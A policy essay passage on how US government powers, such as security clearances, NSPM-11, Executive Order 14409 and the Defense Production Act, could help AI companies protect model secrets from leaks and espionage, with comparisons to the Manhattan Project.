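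In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to refuse the same demands. More than thirty employees of the two companies, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, later backed Anthropic in a court filing.

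OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal taking effect. The company said the agreement contained similar limits, but Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over it in March.

These employees took a competitor's side against their own government, which would have been hard to imagine at the wartime laboratories. The protest involved no stolen files, and its signatories may be reliable at keeping a training method secret. But it suggests that many of them would not accept national defence as a sufficient reason for secrecy. A company that asked them to hide its work because the Pentagon needed it would first have to convince them that helping the Pentagon was right.

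### Disagreement about racing

The scientists at Chicago could agree that Germany must not get the bomb first, but AI researchers disagree about whether anyone should hurry. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About a third chose a slower pace than the current one, and slightly more chose a faster one. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave advanced AI at least a one-in-ten chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey included academics, so it is only a rough guide to opinion inside the companies.

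Some employees have made their silence conditional. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to create anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to accept that people might publicly disclose confidential information about risks if those channels did not exist. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

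That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The governor vetoed it. Like Szilard's petitioners, these people used permitted channels, but they could also speak publicly, and they could leave if their employer ignored them.

### Mission and the fear of theft

Beliefs other than patriotism may also be strong enough to keep people quiet. Someone who joins Anthropic because they think careful developers should stay ahead of careless ones has a good reason to hide its methods from rivals. A physicist in 1942 who feared a German bomb would have reasoned similarly. Anthropic's relatively high staff retention fits this idea, although the rising value of its shares would also explain it.

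Fear of theft can also unite people who disagree about much else. A researcher who opposes military contracts may be just as unwilling as a colleague who supports them to see a foreign army get the model. The OpenAI employees who warned their board about weak security wanted more secrecy than their managers did, without anyone having to compel them.

Some AI staff accept secrecy because they believe in their company's mission, but the company has to keep earning that consent. AI staff ask whether their company is living up to its mission. Workers at Oak Ridge did not ask this about the Army, because its mission was to win the war and they could follow its progress in the newspapers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Staff who believe in the mission may also think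 another company would serve it better. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly for that reason, and they took their knowledge of how to train large models with them.

Even when consent to secrecy is strong, a few people don't share it. The essay on nuclear espionage estimates that Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees. It predicts that people who spy on AI companies will have a wider range of motives, including nationalism, the belief that software should be open to all, and money, which is a stronger motive where penalties are lower. This list is a reasoned guess, since few known cases exist to test it. Linwei Ding, who started his own company while copying Google's files, fits the financial motive best.

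An older case shows how nationalism can lead an employee to take secrets from a company in peacetime. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm that helped to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took the designs to Pakistan and used them to start its enrichment programme. His colleagues had no reason to regard Pakistan as an enemy, and he had no legal reason to do so.

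A company can do more about dissent than about nationality or greed. It can listen to employees who object, as Franck did, before they leak secrets, as Hall did. Nobody knows whether a hearing would have satisfied Hall, who at 19 had already decided that the Soviet Union needed the bomb. The Chicago scientists stayed silent even after the government dismissed their concerns, because the country was still at war. An AI company that set up a similar channel for dissent and then ignored the concerns raised could expect some of its staff to resign or go to the press.

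## Powers a government could lend to a company

When a company's staff disagree about why a secret matters, the company has to rely more on the law to keep it, and only the government can use the laws that help most. An American company can borrow some of that power, for example by taking on classified work or accepting help from the intelligence agencies. Each route brings in officials who want something in return, usually access to the company's models or a say in how people use them.

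### Classified contracts

Private firms have held classified information for decades. The current rules are in the operating manual of the National Industrial Security Program, 32 CFR part 117. A company can join the program only if a federal agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for specific work that requires classified information.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the industrial security programme for the Pentagon and most other departments, examines the whole company before clearing it for classified work. The most senior manager, the security officer and the person in charge of detecting insider threats all need personal clearances. The company has to declare its foreign shareholders, loans and income. If a foreign investor could influence its decisions, the company may have to appoint cleared American directors or keep the investor away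 from the classified work. Funds owned by Gulf states have bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, though a small stake without a board seat should be easy to deal with.

Employees with security clearances accept obligations that an ordinary employer couldn't impose. They sign a lifelong secrecy agreement with the government, report foreign travel and contacts, and consent to continuing checks of their criminal and financial records. Officials can use intelligence files when deciding whether to clear someone. The employer usually learns the decision but not the reasons.

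Clearing a company commonly takes several months. In late 2024 the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average, and Secret cases took between four and five, but some people get an interim clearance much sooner. The government pays for the background investigations. The company pays for security staff, alarmed rooms and the salaries of people waiting for clearance, and it can charge some of these costs to its contracts.

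Clearance rules protect classified information, not a company's ordinary research, though an engineer who took a commercial method to a rival might lose their clearance. The company can't get around this by clearing all its researchers, because it may request clearances only for people whose work requires them. Only American citizens can hold a full clearance. A foreign employee with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, up to the Secret level, but not to Restricted Data.

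Several AI companies took on national security work for the US government in 2025. In January, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In July, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These deals gave the companies a reason to seek security clearances for some of their staff, but most of their research remained unclassified.

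### The help in Memorandum 11

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) offered companies help that didn't require a classified contract. He told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks with the companies, help vet staff, improve the security of data centres and do security research that companies can't undertake alone.

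The vetting partnerships in the National Security Memorandum on AI come closer than any other available option to the background checks that a company can't do for itself. But the memorandum binds nobody outside the government, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the partnerships are voluntary. They add no penalty for an employee who leaks, and an applicant can refuse to be vetted and work elsewhere.

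The memorandum is also vague about what vetting help means. An intelligence agency that knows an applicant has met a foreign officer may not want to reveal how it knows, so it might warn the company without explaining why. If the company rejected the applicant and was sued for discrimination, it would struggle to defend its decision. The government could avoid that problem by making the decision itself, as it does with security clearances, but this would require a law or a contract.

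The 120 days ran out on 3 October. Trump did not require the agencies to announce which companies had joined, so outsiders can't easily judge the results.

In the same memorandum, Trump set a policy that no company should be able to disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A company that insisted on limits like those Anthropic defended against the Pentagon in February could lose its contracts, and probably some of the goodwill that government help with vetting depends on.

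The government has reasons to want this control. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate". The government therefore bargains with the companies more than Groves had to with his contractors.

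### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners.

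The order is mainly about cyber defence and does little for a company's secrecy. Officials must protect what a company gives them, with safeguards against insiders and limits on use and disclosure. A separate law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. The order puts no duty on the company's own staff or its rivals, and it gives another group access to an unreleased model. Because the measurements are classified, a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold and be unable to tell most of its engineers why.

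The burden on the company is small, because it may have to wait up to 30 days but can decline to take part. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models. Ten days later, though, the Commerce Department used a different legal authority to impose one on two models in a letter to Anthropic.

The Trump administration finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline and invited companies to a meeting about it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

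Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal oversight at the White House in September, and they made further voluntary commitments in December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. The companies also agreed to publish a plan for technical controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Those controls would not necessarily stop an employee from copying a model.

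The government may take a further step in early 2027, when a "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it in October and gave it 120 days. Its charter includes recommending how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

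### The Defense Production Act

Groves got scarce equipment by putting priority ratings on his orders, and presidents have had a similar power since the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under Title I, a company that receives a rated order must accept it, with some exceptions, and fill it before unrated ones. Wilfully refusing can bring up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Permanent provisions of the Act also protect a company from lawsuits over other contracts it breaks to comply.

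An AI company with a rated government contract to build a secure data centre could pass the priority rating on to its suppliers and get transformers or specialised chips ahead of other buyers. The Pentagon could also use a rated order to put itself ahead of the company's other customers. During the dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, press reports said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to adapt Claude to military needs. It is doubtful that a priority rating can oblige a firm to remove restrictions from its product, because the Act was written to speed up the supply of goods.

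Another provision lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required reports from companies training models with more than a certain amount of computing, including how they protected the weights. The reports covered models in training whether or not a company planned to release them. The Act restricts publication of what the government collects this way, so the reports threatened trade secrets less than most disclosure rules do. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

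The Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements is its least noticed part and might be its most useful for secrecy. It lets competitors cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defence if they are accused of breaking competition law. The president must first find a threat to national defence, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would work. AI companies could use such an agreement to adopt the same vetting and data-centre rules, so that none loses staff or time to a laxer rival. That would address much of Aschenbrenner's worry that strict security puts a company behind its competitors. An agreement not to hire one another's researchers would be much harder to justify, because the Justice Department has taken a firm line against such deals.

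The Act doesn't allow a president to classify a company's research, investigate its staff or stop an engineer from resigning. The original law was broader. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, it had seven parts, which included powers to requisition property, set wages and settle labour disputes. Congress let four of the seven expire in 1953. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

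The remaining Defense Production Act powers are temporary, and they lapsed in October and November 2025 during a government shutdown. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, although they can arguably place rated orders under existing ones (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). At the beginning of September, Trump signed a stopgap law (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) that moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A separate bill would extend the Act for five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

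The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the rules on voluntary agreements among the few sections of the act that don't expire, so they would survive a lapse.

### Models that never leave the building

Most of these measures take effect when a company releases a model or sells it to the government, so they don't cover the months when only the company's staff use it. The America First Policy Institute estimated that in early 2026 these internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It also points out that the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, because the company has never released a model.

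Executive Order 14409 covers this period only in part. Developers can ask officials whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, but the access the order describes comes before release to outside partners, so the order sets no date for access to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The Commerce Department's letters in June had the same gap.

The institute proposes three remedies. Officials could read the existing voluntary framework as covering any model that matches or beats the company's best on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. The president could require access to such models. Or companies could send the government regular reports, perhaps monthly, on their internal models' capabilities, computing use and vulnerabilities. A reporting rule would be the easiest to justify under current law, since Biden had already based one on the Defense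 Production Act. The institute does not explain which law would let a president demand access to a model that a company isn't selling.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

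The American AI Security Act would make NSA testing compulsory but tie it to deployment. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, and the company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government narrower power. Only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge and could act only over a few kinds of catastrophe (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Any of these bills that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will die with the current Congress, and Democrats will then control both houses while Trump holds the veto.

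Closing the gap has mixed effects on secrecy. A model that only a company's staff can reach is easier to protect than one on sale. Giving the NSA access adds people and systems that an enemy could attack, although the agency is better defended than most AI companies. The institute's strongest argument is that if China stole a model the American government had never seen, China would have better cyber tools than the people defending American networks.

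### A statute like the Atomic Energy Act

The companies are least protected against an engineer who publishes a method out of principle. Congress could try to address this by treating AI secrets as it treats Restricted Data. Such a law would bind outsiders as well as staff, and the courts might object to restricting outsiders. The government dropped the *Progressive* case before an appeals court could rule on a similar restriction.

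The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went through Congress in about eight months. Applying it took longer and put a considerable burden on the industry. The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of contractors' employees before those employees could see Restricted Data. The Act also made the government the sole owner of the material for bombs and reactors and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own a power reactor until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

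An AI secrecy law would not have to include government ownership. But if it covered training methods already in use, thousands of people at each company, many of them foreign nationals, would suddenly need security clearances for what they already knew. A company might then need permission from Washington to work with its cloud supplier or its London office. These restrictions would be a heavy burden for a company that wanted protection against a single indiscreet engineer.

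A narrower law could make it a crime to disclose an unreleased model's weights or a method the company had registered with the government. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to profit. The law would cover only people who had received the secret in confidence. Judges have been much more willing to enforce secrecy on people who agreed to it, as the Supreme Court did with a former CIA officer in *Snepp*. Congress would still have to let employees report dangers, or the law would threaten whistleblowers with prison.

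### Proposals for a government project

Other proposals would bring the company into a national effort. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence its leading recommendation. The details mostly concerned money and supplies. The commission wanted Congress to allow multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI items a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. These measures would make the government a very large customer, as it was in the war, but not the only one.

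Aschenbrenner predicted a closer arrangement, in which the government would become deeply involved by about 2027 or 2028, possibly through a joint venture with AI and cloud companies, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the companies to defence contractors, which remain private but do what the Pentagon asks.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier written a report on AI risks for the State Department, examined what security such a project would need. They consulted former special forces and intelligence officers and visited a data centre. They concluded that leading data centres were open to spying and sabotage, so designers would have to build security in from the beginning. They described one attack that would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion site out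 of action for six months or more. Their advisers had useful experience of attacking buildings, but the report withheld some details, so readers have to take part of the case on trust.

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests that Washington would more probably gain control step by step. The government would add requirements as its worries grew, without ever formally taking a company over. Events in 2026 look more like this than like a new Manhattan Project. Within six months the government had run voluntary tests on models, restricted two of them by letter, offered vetting and obtained promises about internal controls. But these steps came from different departments with different aims, and the Commerce Department reversed its own within three weeks.

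Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research by joining the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers with private companies. Of the official programmes, it borrows most from the Manhattan Project's name. Trump compared its urgency to the wartime project's, but he did not give it that project's isolation or a single commander with authority over the companies.

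### The case against

A secret project run under today's clearance rules would exclude more foreigners than the Manhattan Project did. Enrico Fermi in 1942 and Joseph Rotblat were foreign citizens, so neither could have held an ordinary clearance under these rules, and the limited access open to foreign employees would not have let them see Restricted Data. Congress could write exceptions like the one in the 1940 law, but officials would then have to accept risks they have spent decades learning to avoid. Without exceptions, a project might lose a large share of the country's best researchers, and some would go to its competitors abroad.

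Clearances would also slow the work. If a researcher waited eight months to start, colleagues would have replaced at least one generation of models by then. The Army shortened such delays by letting people begin under interim clearances and monitoring them, and a modern project could do the same. It would still lose time to compartmentalisation, which frustrated wartime scientists even though they had no rivals nearby.

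Secrecy also keeps out critics who might find mistakes. The government's testing framework is an early example. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish it, and developers of open models were largely left out of the preview that big companies received. Large companies could shape rules that their smaller competitors had not read. In a fully classified project, an employee who thought a model was dangerous could go to an inspector general or certain members of Congress, but could be imprisoned for taking the evidence to a newspaper.

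Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in late 2024 against merging Western AI efforts into one project. They thought the effect on security was unclear, since one project would be easier to guard but would attract more spies. Their main worry was that it would put enormous power in a few hands and remove the competitors who might restrain them. Groves had some of that power over a weapon that only a government could use, whereas the head of an AI project might have it over a technology that much of the economy depends on.

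Nvidia's troubles in November 2026 suggest that politicians won't always use their influence over a company to protect secrets. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, but was back in the job within eleven days. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied the board directly, and that he and his vice-president pressed directors to reinstate Huang. Groves also overruled his security officers over Oppenheimer, but he was accountable for keeping the bomb secret, whereas Trump had no formal authority over Nvidia and would not suffer the consequences if he was wrong.

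Government employees leak as well. The threat of a long prison sentence did not deter Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, from posting hundreds of pages of classified documents to an online chat group. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years, far more than Linwei Ding got for copying Google's files.

A different objection is that governments have usually kept military uses of a technology secret without taking over the industry behind it. Lockheed was still building airliners when its F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981. The Air Force kept the aircraft secret until 1988, while Lockheed's passenger jets kept flying and people continued to study aerodynamics. On this view, an AI company could sell its ordinary models openly and adapt separate ones for the armed forces on classified networks, much as some already do.

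Lockheed kept the F-117 secret while selling airliners, which contained few clues to its design. An AI company could similarly sell a general model while keeping secret a version trained on intelligence reports, or the way a commander uses it. The comparison works badly if the general model is itself dangerous, because the same weights could help a customer fix software and help an attacker break it. The commercial model may also contain most of what makes the military version valuable.

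A large secret project might also provoke the race it was meant to win. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an American crash programme and might sabotage it. The Army could hide reactors in the desert in 1943, before satellites existed, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is visible from space, even if nobody outside knows what is being trained there.

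### What no peacetime law supplies

The government can still lend land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centres. A company there could have federal land around its building, but its researchers would not have to live on the site, and the Army would not read their mail. Federal agents now generally need a judge's order to read an American's letters or messages without consent.

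The government can't lend a company the power of the draft, because Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could be conscripted. Young men still have to register, but without conscription the government has no deferments to withdraw. An employee who quits therefore loses pay and shares but doesn't risk being sent to war. No law lets officials force civilians to stay in their jobs, either.

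The Army can enlist or commission only volunteers. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Reserve to advise it, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and Meta's Andrew Bosworth. Military law applies to part-time reservists mainly while they are on duty. By contrast, the technicians of the Special Engineer Detachment were under military law at all times, and the Army chose their posts.

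The government can still detain enemy aliens, but only during a declared war or an actual or threatened invasion or "predatory incursion". When Trump invoked this power in 2025 against members of a Venezuelan gang, detainees challenged him in several courts. The government might warn an AI company that one of its engineers is working for a foreign state. But if the engineer has broken no law, the most the government can usually do in peacetime is revoke a visa or a clearance, which doesn't affect an American citizen without a clearance.
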